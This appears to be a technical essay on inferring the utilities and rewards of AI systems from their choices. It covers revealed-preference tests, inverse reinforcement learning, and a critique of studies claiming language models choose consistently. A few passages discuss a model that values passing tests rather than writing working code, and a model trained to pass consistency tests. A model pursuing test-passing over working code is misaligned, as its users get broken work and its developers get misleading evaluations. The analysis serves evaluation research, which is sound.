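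| Order of the menu | Recovered value of debugging minus translating | Total money pump per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging always first | +0.6 | 0 |
| Translating always first | −1.4 | 0 |
| Random order | −0.4 | 0.05 |

If debugging always comes first, the system passes the test perfectly, and the tester wrongly concludes that the system prefers debugging. The extra point for coming first is a constant part of debugging's apparent value, so no cycle can reveal it. The recovered utility still predicts new choices correctly as long as the order stays the same.

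When the order is random, the record violates cyclic monotonicity and the system looks less consistent, but the estimate is correct. The bias raises debugging's apparent value in half of the situations and lowers it in the other half, and the errors cancel because the bonuses are evenly spread. The tester can also recover the utility separately for each order. The average of the two estimates is the true gap, −0.4, and half their difference is the size of the bias, 1.

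This kind of bias also violates the condition for recovering the utility when mistakes are random. When the system's preference between two options is weaker than its bias, it picks whichever comes first. If the options are shown in random order, it then picks the better one only half the time, however many choices the tester records.

The tester can remove the effect of order by showing the same task in either position. A bias that always accompanies the same task is harder to remove. If every menu describes debugging with a phrase that adds 1 point to its appeal, the recovered value of debugging includes that point. To separate the effect of the phrase from the value of the task, the tester has to describe the task in other words.

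## Recovering the reward of an agent that acts over many steps

An AI agent often acts over many steps, as when it edits a program, runs the tests and edits again. The reward for an action may come only later, so a tester who sees the agent debug can't tell whether it values debugging itself or something that debugging leads to. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's rewards from such behaviour.

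The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The agent tries to maximise its expected total discounted reward.

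### One policy fits many rewards

An agent that moves from one place to another may like the second place or dislike the first, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to one square. It may care only about that square, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square on the way.

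For one kind of agent we can write down every reward that fits. An entropy-regularised agent, the many-step version of a softmax chooser, maximises its discounted rewards plus a bonus at each step for spreading its probability over several actions. The bonus is the entropy of its policy, $-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards that produce a given policy $\pi$ are exactly

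$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]+\nu(s),$$

where $\nu$ is any function that gives each state a number, and the average is over the possible next states.

The formula follows from how the agent chooses. Let $V(s)$ be the most the agent can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, including the entropy bonuses. The long-run value of action $a$ is $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and the best policy is softmax choice over these values, so $\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Rearranging gives the formula with $V$ in place of $\nu$. The tester can observe $\pi$ but not $V$, and Cao and colleagues show that any $\nu$ is the true $V$ for the reward that the formula produces from it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy contains only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $n$ degrees of freedom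 remain.

Suppose an agent is always either debugging or translating, and at each step picks which to do next. It picks debugging 80% of the time, whatever it is doing now, and its discount factor is 0.9. Reward A in the table sets $\nu$ to 0 in both states. Reward B sets $\nu$ to 5 when the current task is debugging and to 0 when it is translating.

| Current task | Next task | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
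|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Debugging | 80% | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| Debugging | Translating | 20% | −1.61 | 3.39 |
| Translating | Debugging | 80% | −0.22 | −4.72 |
| Translating | Translating | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |

Under reward A, picking debugging gives 1.39 more than picking translating. Under reward B it gives 3.11 less, yet the agent behaves the same way. Compared with reward A, reward B gives 4.5 less for picking debugging but 5 more at the next step, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the two changes cancel. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping.

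The formula also gives a reward for every policy that takes each action with positive probability, so observing one policy in one environment can never refute the hypothesis that the agent maximises a reward.

### What plays the part of prices

In the static test, the tester makes the hypothesis refutable by varying prices or payments. Krishnamurthy compares this with classical inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer passively watches an optimal agent in one environment. Both methods solve a set of linear inequalities for unknown values. In the classical method, each inequality requires the agent's action to have at least as much long-run value as some alternative. In Afriat's theorem, each inequality compares the bundles bought in two situations. Krishnamurthy adds Afriat's inequalities around a cycle to get cyclic monotonicity, with each step weighted by the value of money,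 $\lambda$.

A tester can apply ordinary cyclic monotonicity, without the weights, to an agent that acts over many steps by adding known payments to its rewards. Let $x(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent expects to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. A payment of $m(s,a)$ for each such action then adds $m\cdot x$ to the agent's expected total. The rest of the total depends only on $x$, so this is quasi-linear utility with $x$ as the bundle. If the environment and starting state stay the same, then for any cycle of payment schemes

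$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} m^{t_k}\cdot\left(x^{t_k}-x^{t_{k+1}}\right)\;\ge\;0 .$$

The tester can thus check whether the agent's whole course of behaviour responds consistently to payments, and can measure the difference in value between two courses in points. But the tester can't learn $\nu$ from payments, because the deposits and refunds cancel over the whole run, except for the value of $\nu$ in the starting state, which is the same for every policy. In the example, a payment of 1 for picking debugging raises debugging's share from 80% to 92% under either reward.

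Changing the discount factor does separate the two rewards. At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent still picks debugging 80% of the time under reward A, but only 35% of the time under reward B, because the refund is now worth 2.5 instead of 4.5. Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for entropy-regularised agents observed in two environments. If the discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough, either no single reward explains both policies, or the reward is unique up to an additive constant. In the example, if an agent picks debugging equally often in both states at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.5, no fixed reward explains its behaviour.

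A tester usually can't set an AI agent's discount factor, but can announce a chance that the job will end after each step. If the agent believes the announcement, a 44% chance of ending has the same effect as lowering its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5.

The two environments should differ substantially. Suppose reward A is the true one and the tester records 10,000 choices under each discount factor. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the standard error of the estimated gap in $\nu$ between the two states is about 0.09. With 0.9 and 0.89 it is about 3.5, too large to tell reward A from reward B.

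A known deadline can replace the second environment. At the last step the agent has no future to plan for, so it would pick debugging 80% of the time under reward A and 4% under reward B. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour before a deadline determines the reward, except for an added constant, provided that the reward does not change over time and the tester knows what the final state is worth. For example, if actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent can either stay in its starting state or reach any other state within $d$ steps, a job of $d+1$ steps is long enough.

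### Redesigning the environment

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can choose what every action does. The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on its current state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The experimenter then pairs up the preferred states and repeats this until only the best is left. A similar procedure finds the worst.

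In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of reaching the best state, its current state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for all these states at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough.

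The odds of the gamble measure how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, as points do in the static test, but the recovered scale is only relative. Complete indifference also fits any behaviour, as it does in a static test without payments.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in 100-square mazes where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of 1,300 methods that used a single maze had a largest error that averaged more than 5. Amin and Singh suggest choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

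An auditor may have only logs of past behaviour. However long the logs are, they don't show what would have happened after actions that nobody tried. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, therefore estimate two sets of rewards. Every reward in the smaller set fits the agent's behaviour, and the larger set includes every reward that might fit. If a coding agent never came across a production password in the logged sessions, an auditor can infer almost nothing from the logs about its reward for using one.

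### Small errors in the model of the agent

The freedom in $\nu$ matters little if the agent stays in the environment where the tester observed it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that all rewards that fit an entropy-regularised agent rank every policy in that environment in the same order. The same is true of an agent that applies the softmax rule to the long-run values of its actions. If the agent always acts optimally, the rewards that fit usually agree only on which policies are best, because the agent's behaviour gives no information about how it ranks the others.

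The guarantee disappears if the discount factor or the effects of actions change at all. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when one is the opposite of the other. After any change in the discount factor, however small, rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be at distance 1. (The only exception is an environment where actions have no effect on the next state.)

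The two-task example shows how this can happen. If $\nu$ is 500 instead of 5 when the current task is debugging, the reward still fits the original policy perfectly. But when the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, each refund loses 5 in value, and the agent picks debugging only 3% of the time, down from 80%. This is a worst case. If every reward is between −10 and 10, the same change can lower the share of debugging only to about 78%.

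Changes in the effects of actions cause similar trouble when the reward depends on the outcome. If an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 100 for success and −100 for failure leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 0 for both. If the chance of success rises to 51%, the action's average reward becomes 2, and with larger rewards and penalties it could be any amount.

These results also mean that a slightly wrong assumption about the agent can ruin the estimate. If the tester assumes the wrong discount factor, the recovered reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, however small the error in the discount factor. For a language model acting as an agent, nobody knows the right discount factor, and the model may not discount at a constant rate.

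A wrong temperature in the softmax rule is harmless to the ranking of policies, because it only stretches or shrinks the recovered reward. A tester who only wants to know which policies are best can use the softmax rule for any agent that takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. If the tester instead assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, no error in that assumption is harmless.

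A small sampling error can also greatly change the recovered reward. An agent that picks debugging 50.1% of the time is hard to tell apart from one that picks it 49.9% of the time, but their recovered rewards may point in opposite directions. Skalse and Abate prove that every rule under which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this problem. Their proof relies on rewards close to zero, so the result is less worrying for an agent with strong preferences.

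### When the decision procedure is unknown too

So far the tester has known, at least roughly, how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. A planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy, so it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The pair explains the agent's behaviour if $p(R)$ is the observed policy.

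Any reward can then explain any behaviour, because the planner may produce the observed policy whatever the reward is. More data, even from new environments, would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, which can cover every situation the agent might face.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, which works when the planner is known. Shehab and colleagues study entropy-regularised agents whose reward may change at every step, so even more rewards fit the behaviour than if the reward were fixed. They choose the reward that changes the fewest times and give an efficient algorithm for finding it. However, this choice is an assumption about the reward and can't be inferred from the behaviour.

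With an unknown planner, simplicity fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd explanations are about that simple, since each needs only the policy and a few more lines of code:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always outputs the observed policy.
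- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and maximises its immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and minimises its immediate reward.

If we reverse the sign of an agent's reward and also make its planner pursue the opposite of that reward, the agent's behaviour stays the same and the program describing it gets barely longer. So we can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants working code from one that wants broken code and always acts against its own wishes.

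The argument also applies to the static test. Choices that satisfy cyclic monotonicity are consistent with a system that maximises the recovered utility plus points. They are equally consistent with a system that dislikes points, has the opposite utility for every task and always picks the option it likes least. Likewise, a system that favours the first task on the menu may have a bias, or it may value doing whatever comes first.

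Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. They support this claim with examples but do not prove it. The argument is less convincing for a simple machine. If a chess program searches for winning moves, saying so may be the shortest explanation of its play. But the absurd explanations are only a few lines longer, so simplicity would still only weakly favour the right one.

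### Assumptions and evidence that separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable reward or a roughly rational planner. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. In a test with payments, the assumption that the system prefers more points and chooses accordingly rules out the reversed explanation. The system's choices cannot confirm this assumption, so a report on the test should state it.

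One way to learn about the planner is to give the agent tasks whose reward the tester knows, record its mistakes, and then infer the unknown reward from its behaviour elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties. The approach assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks, but a model that does very well when explicitly told to maximise points may be much less systematic when nobody tells it what to aim for.

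The tester may not need to separate the planner from the reward. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, notes that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data can favour one over the other. An auditor who only wants to forecast the present system's choices can therefore use either theory. But the difference matters to a developer who wants to give the system what it values or make it better at pursuing its aims. With that improvement, a system that wants working code would write better code, while one that wants broken code and has been acting against its own wishes might start writing broken code.

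The developer of an AI system also knows how it was trained, which is evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. Suppose training rewarded working code and the system now writes working code. Anyone who claims that the system prefers broken code and chooses what it least prefers must explain why training would have produced both reversals. Still, the system's own reward may differ from the training reward. A system that values working code and one that values passing the tests would earn the same reward on every training task where the two coincide. To distinguish them, the tester needs tasks where wrong code can pass the tests.

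Access to the network's internals could rule out other explanations. A planner that ignores its reward needs no internal estimate of how good an outcome is. If researchers found such an estimate, and changing it altered the system's choices across many tasks as a change in reward would, they would have evidence that the system does not use such a planner. They would still have to decide which parts of the network count as the reward and which as the planner. An internal quantity that rises whenever the system picks the first task on the menu could be part of either.

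## Judging reports that language models choose consistently

Researchers have reported consistent choices in language models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, but they have tested different kinds of consistency. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* and *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) tested GARP. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and a study by Wang and colleagues looked for cycles in choices between pairs of options. None of the four studies tested cyclic monotonicity.

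| Study | Models | Condition | Random choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GARP, two goods, 25 budgets | 99.9% of random choosers fail | Average Afriat index of 0.997 to 0.999 |
| Seror | 39 models available in October 2024 | GARP, five moral questions, up to 160 menus | 1,000 random records per model | 7 models beat 95% of random records; highest index 0.417 |
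| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models, including GPT-4o | No cycles among 500 outcomes | 25% of triples form cycles | Below 1% for the largest models |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 | No cycles among questions or work tasks | 25% of triples form cycles | Fewer cycles in more capable models, clearly so only for questions |

The figure of 25% comes from flipping a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple. This has eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles.

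### A near-perfect score with two goods

In 2023, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points between two goods at 25 randomly drawn pairs of prices. The researchers repeated this 100 times in each of four domains: risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or for someone else, and meat or tomatoes. In each domain, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP exactly. Americans who did the same tasks had average Afriat indices between 0.963 and 0.985, lower than GPT-3.5's in every domain.

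However, a model can also get a perfect score by following a simple arithmetic rule. Suppose that a point buys $M$ units of good A or $N$ units of good B, and that the model divides its points between A and B in the ratio $M:N$. Its choices then maximise $\sqrt{x_A}+\sqrt{x_B}$, so they always satisfy GARP.

GPT-3.5 may have done something close to this. The researchers fitted utility functions that rank bundles by $\alpha x_A^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)x_B^{\rho}$. The ratio rule would give 0.5 for both $\alpha$ and $\rho$. Across the four domains, the estimates for GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.50 to 0.51 for $\alpha$ and from 0.47 to 0.52 for $\rho$. The estimates for people varied much more, from 0.51 to 0.74 for $\alpha$ and from 0.33 to 0.98 for $\rho$. I suspect GPT-3.5 was mostly applying a rule to the numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods were.

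The researchers also checked that GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. The average correlation was −0.95 or stronger in every domain. But a model that ignored prices and always spent 50 points on each good would have a correlation of exactly −1, because 50 points buy less of a more expensive good. It would also satisfy GARP and, as long as every budget is 100 points, cyclic monotonicity.

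*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and suggests that richer tests would be more demanding. With two goods, any set of choices that violates GARP contains a pair that violates it, but with three goods the violation may appear only in a cycle of three or more choices. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three goods. Only 20 people satisfied GARP, and the average Afriat index was 0.870.

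Andrews also shows how to prevent ties from hiding violations, as they did in the earlier example where Afriat's index was 1 despite a violation. The tester draws prices independently from a continuous range. If the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the current prices and budget, exact ties have probability zero. An index of 1 then means that the choices satisfy GARP.

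### Moral choices and expert roles

Seror asked models how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 5, with five statements, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. A higher answer may not have higher utility for a model, so each menu started from a corner of the scale, such as 5 for every statement. Each step away from the corner had a price of 2 for one statement and 1 for each of the others, and the steps in every option had a total price of 12. The 32 corners and five lists of prices gave 160 menus, each showing 100 randomly drawn options.

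No model came close to satisfying GARP. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest index, 0.417. Seror therefore tested whether each model did better than random choice. Seven models did so at the 5% level: that version of Gemini, Claude 3 Sonnet, a preview version of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B.

If all 39 models chose at random, about two would pass. Seven passed, which is good evidence that some were not choosing at random but doesn't show which ones. The lowest p-value was 0.006, above the threshold of about 0.001 that a standard correction for testing 39 models would require. Passing also had no obvious link with capability, since Llama 3.2 1B passed while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B did not.

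The low indices are not strong evidence of inconsistency either. Seror points out that a model's best option may be missing from a menu that shows only a random selection of the options. The calculation can then count an option the model never saw as rejected, so even an agent with a stable utility function could violate GARP. A tester could avoid this by counting only options on the menu as rejected, or could simulate a consistent agent on the same menus to see what index it gets.

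Seror also estimated each model's ideal answers, and most were near 2.5, the middle of the scale. Random choices would also average close to the middle, because the menus start from corners all over the scale, so these estimates don't necessarily mean that the models hold moderate views. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to every statement when it could answer freely, yet its estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 2.8.

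Assigned roles may also reduce consistency. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found that prompts assigning expert roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced compliance with GARP. A record that mixes several roles can fail even if each role has stable values, as with the engineer and the editor. Andrews therefore recommends keeping the role fixed within each set of choices, which rules out differences between roles as the reason for a failure.

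### Cycles among pairs of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models only stated their preferences, and nothing happened as a result. The researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent.

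They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ follows its own normal distribution, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, independently of the others. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, we calculate

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The model should choose $x$ with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if the mean for $x$ is 1 higher than the mean for the other option and the two variances add up to 1, then $z=1$ and the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

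The researchers saved queries by concentrating on pairs with similar estimated utilities and few previous comparisons. Comparing such pairs, like offering payments that halve an interval, helps to measure the utilities but rarely tests whether any utility function fits the choices.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, made more decisive choices with fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted those choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed cycles. Andrews considers the strength of this finding contested because later tests by Ajayi and colleagues still found substantial incoherence.

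A cycle rate of 1% is far below the 25% for random choice, but a very coarse ranking is enough to achieve it. Suppose a model sorts the outcomes into five equally large grades, from excellent to terrible, and flips a coin between outcomes of the same grade. Three random outcomes all have the same grade about 4% of the time, and a quarter of those triples form cycles, so the overall rate is 1%. A utility function with five levels would also predict about 90% of the model's choices between random pairs. So we can't tell from a low cycle rate whether the smaller differences between fitted utilities mean anything.

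The accuracy of the fit doesn't settle this either, because it measures only whether the fitted utilities predict which option the model picks more often. If they give an option a 55% chance of being picked and the model picks it 95% of the time, the prediction still counts as correct. High accuracy therefore supports the order of the utilities but is only weak evidence about the size of the gaps between them.

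### Why a transitive ranking can fail cyclic monotonicity

Suppose a system ranks four combinations of a task and a payment as follows, from best to worst:

1. translating for 102 points
2. debugging for 100 points
3. debugging for nothing
4. translating for 5 points

The ranking is transitive, and the system always prefers more points for the same task. A Thurstonian model that treats the combinations as four separate outcomes could fit the choices arbitrarily closely.

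Now the tester offers debugging for 0 points or translating for 5, and then debugging for 100 or translating for 102. The system debugs the first time and translates the second, earning 102 points. If it had translated first and debugged second, it would have earned 105 points for the same tasks, so its choices violate cyclic monotonicity. The first choice implies that debugging is worth at least 5 points more than translating, but the second implies that it is worth at most 2 points more.

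Conversely, a system that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, when none of the options carries a payment, still passes cyclic monotonicity because it could be indifferent between all three. Neither counting cycles among unpaid options nor testing cyclic monotonicity can therefore replace the other.

A Thurstonian fit doesn't provide a numeraire, because it measures utility relative to the randomness of the choices. If two systems both value debugging 3 points more than translating, the fit will show a larger gap between the two tasks for the system that chooses less randomly.

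Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing the size of the gaps between utilities when they added lotteries. If the utilities measure strength of preference, an even chance of two outcomes should have a utility equal to the average of theirs. The difference between the lottery's utility and that average was smaller in more capable models.

Their best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, also depends on the size of the gaps between utilities. They fitted a curve $a\ln N+b$ to the utilities of outcomes involving $N$ lives from each country, then calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. Small errors in the utilities can cause large errors in this rate. If $a$ were 0.2 for both countries, for example, a difference of 0.46 in $b$ would produce a rate of ten to one. They did not offer GPT-4o the trade itself, so a tester could check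 the rate by doing that at several ratios.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues had 20 models act on their choices. The models came from ten providers, and the most capable were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, each model chose between two questions, mostly taken from the website Quora, and answered the one it chose. In another, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and began work on the one it chose.

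The question set had 20 questions in each of ten categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The researchers sorted them into 20 groups, each with one question from every category, and compared questions only within a group. Each group of ten contains 120 triples, so a model's cycle rate is the share of 2,400 triples that form cycles. The professional tasks formed 20 groups of nine, which gives 1,680 triples.

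All the comparisons were therefore between different categories, where preferences were often strong. A typical model would pick its favourite category over its least favourite 97% of the time. Choices between two troubleshooting questions would probably have produced more cycles.

For the questions, the logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.67 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. When the researchers excluded models with a strong bias towards the first or second position, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions (14 models) and was −0.25 for the professional tasks (13 models, p = 0.42). With so few models, the true correlation for the professional tasks could plausibly be anywhere between −0.70 and 0.35, so there may be no trend or one as strong as for the questions.

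Position bias matters here because Wang and colleagues showed the options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices. A model that always picked the first option would form cycles in about 25% of triples, although it would look indifferent in the pooled data of Mazeika and colleagues. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, arguing that intransitive choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That makes sense for testing whether the choices fit a ranking, but if we want to know whether more capable models have more coherent values, we could mistake a decline in position bias for an increase in coherence.

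Randomness also produces cycles. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of questions and picks the higher-ranked of any two with probability $p$, independently each time. On average, its choices will form a cycle in a fraction $p(1-p)$ of triples, which is 9% when $p$ is 90% and 3% when $p$ is 97%. So cycles may become rarer only because more capable models choose less randomly or have stronger preferences. In the question experiment, preference strength rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.51.

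A simulation could help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues had already fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which applies the softmax rule to pairs of options, with an added term for position bias. A tester could simulate choices from this model and count the cycles. If the real choices contain no more cycles than the simulated ones, the cycles are not evidence against a single fixed ranking.

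### When training installs consistency

A developer can also train a model to pass these tests. Andrews proposes generating budget problems, collecting the model's choices and penalising it by one minus Afriat's index. This requires no human labels, because the penalty depends only on the model's choices.

Andrews stresses that a consistent model could have any utility function, so other training signals remain essential. A model that spends half of every budget on each good would already have a penalty of zero. Training with this penalty could therefore teach a model a simple rule for budget problems and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

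Aguiar and Kashaev instead used GARP to generate training data. They created 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 budgets to divide among three goods. For each budget, their program drew random divisions until it found one that kept the consumer's record consistent with GARP. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's time-series forecasting model, on these records. The fine-tuning reduced the error in predicting real people's next choices by 31%, and the error over longer periods by 17–18%, even though most of those people violated GARP.

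The experiment measured how well Chronos-2, which is not a language model, predicts people's choices. It did not test whether Chronos-2's own choices are consistent. But the same program could produce many consistent examples for training a language model.

If a developer has trained a model in either way, passing a similar test mainly shows that the training worked. An auditor should ask whether the training included such penalties or data, then test the model on different kinds of options with varying payments. A model trained to satisfy GARP may still fail cyclic monotonicity, which is stricter.

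## Checking whether wording, order and setting change the utility

Changing only the wording can reverse most of a model's answers. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent wordings of a voting problem that set an individual's interest against the group's. The models chose Option B in 4.3% of answers under one wording and 68.8% under the other. A utility function recovered from either wording would poorly predict choices under the other.

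To check a system for such context effects, a tester repeats the elicitation with the same options and payments but a different presentation, then runs the test on all the choices together. Suppose that under one wording a system chooses debugging even though translating would earn 4 points more, and under another it chooses translating when translating earns 2 points more. The choices under each wording pass the test separately, but together they imply that debugging is worth at least 4 points more than translating and also at most 2 points more. No single utility function fits both, and the total money pump is 2 points.

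As in a test with a single wording, a violation may appear only in a longer cycle. The tester therefore has to build one graph from all the choices, because comparing the two records' bounds pair by pair could miss the violation.

### Effects that the inequalities miss

If a friendly tone makes every option on the menu more attractive by the same amount, it doesn't change any choice. If an effect differs between options but stays the same throughout the test, it becomes part of their recovered utilities, as with the phrase that always accompanied debugging in the earlier example.

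The pooled test can therefore detect only effects that the tester varies. If every prompt contains the same instruction to be thrifty, the test can't show what the instruction did. An effect that favours debugging in one presentation and translating in another will cause violations if some payments are close to the levels at which the system switches. A wording that changes how much a point matters will also cause them, because it rescales every gap measured in points.

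### A direct test in dollars

Ford and colleagues came closest to testing language models for a single quasi-linear utility function. They asked models for the value of a single item and for the price change that would make two offers equally good. These answers give exact differences in utility, so the cyclic monotonicity inequalities become equalities. A single utility function fits the answers if and only if the differences add up to zero around every cycle, because the utility of an offer is then the same whichever chain of comparisons leads to it.

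They tested six models on flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three descriptions of a user's priorities for each, such as keeping the fare low. They put the resulting 300 questions to each model 15 times in separate sessions. For each model and description, they found the item values that best fit the average answers and measured the remaining error. They then simulated how large that error would be by chance if one utility function fitted the averages exactly.

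After correction for nine tests, five models failed for all nine descriptions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four. The table gives the typical error of the best-fitting utility function as a share of the listed price. It also shows in how many of 48 comparisons the answers to the two kinds of question clearly disagreed, and in how many they clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Questions disagree | Opposite offers favoured |
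|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen had the largest error for hotels but the fewest failures overall. With only 15 calls per question, a model whose answers vary a lot will have a large error even if it is consistent on average, and any inconsistencies will be harder to detect. Qwen's five passes are therefore weak evidence of consistency.

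The utility function had less freedom to fit the hotel answers, so its larger errors there don't show that the models understood hotels less well. It had 19 free values to fit 38 average answers about flights, but only 3 to fit 23 about hotels. Each of the three hotel rooms also appeared at \$100, \$550 and \$1,000, while most flights and apartments had only one price. The hotel questions were therefore a much stricter test of the assumption that a dollar always counts the same.

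Answers to the same kind of question were more consistent with each other. Ford and colleagues compared the stated gap between two offers with the sum of two smaller steps through a third offer. The two figures clearly disagreed in 6.2% of cases for Qwen, about what chance would produce, and in between 38.5% and 68.8% for the other models. These disagreements were generally smaller than those between the two kinds of question.

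A difference in scale could explain part of this pattern. Suppose a model understates every gap by half when it compares two offers, but not when it values items one at a time. The gaps it states would still sum to zero around every cycle, but they would differ from the gaps between its item values. A difference in scale can't explain the cases where the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers. A constant error in the item values can't be the cause of the pattern, since it cancels when one value is subtracted from another.

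Dividing a comparison into more steps increased the disagreement. For GPT-OSS, the average error rose from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen. For the other models, it was between 10.5% and 17.1% with sixteen steps. This check used only four pairs of offers. Some of the increase is expected because a sum of sixteen noisy averages is less precise than a sum of two.

### Would people do better?

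A model can fail this test even if it represents the user accurately, because quasi-linear utility rules out wealth effects. For someone on a tight budget, for example, an extra \$100 matters more when the rent is \$3,400 a month than when it is \$1,400. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, so their results don't measure how much error paraphrasing would add.

They collected no human answers, and people are inconsistent too. In experiments on risk, people usually pick the safer of two lotteries more often than their stated valuations imply. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce this gap. Suppose someone slightly prefers the safer lottery and their valuations are noisier than their choices. They might pick it 90% of the time but value it more highly only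 60% of the time.

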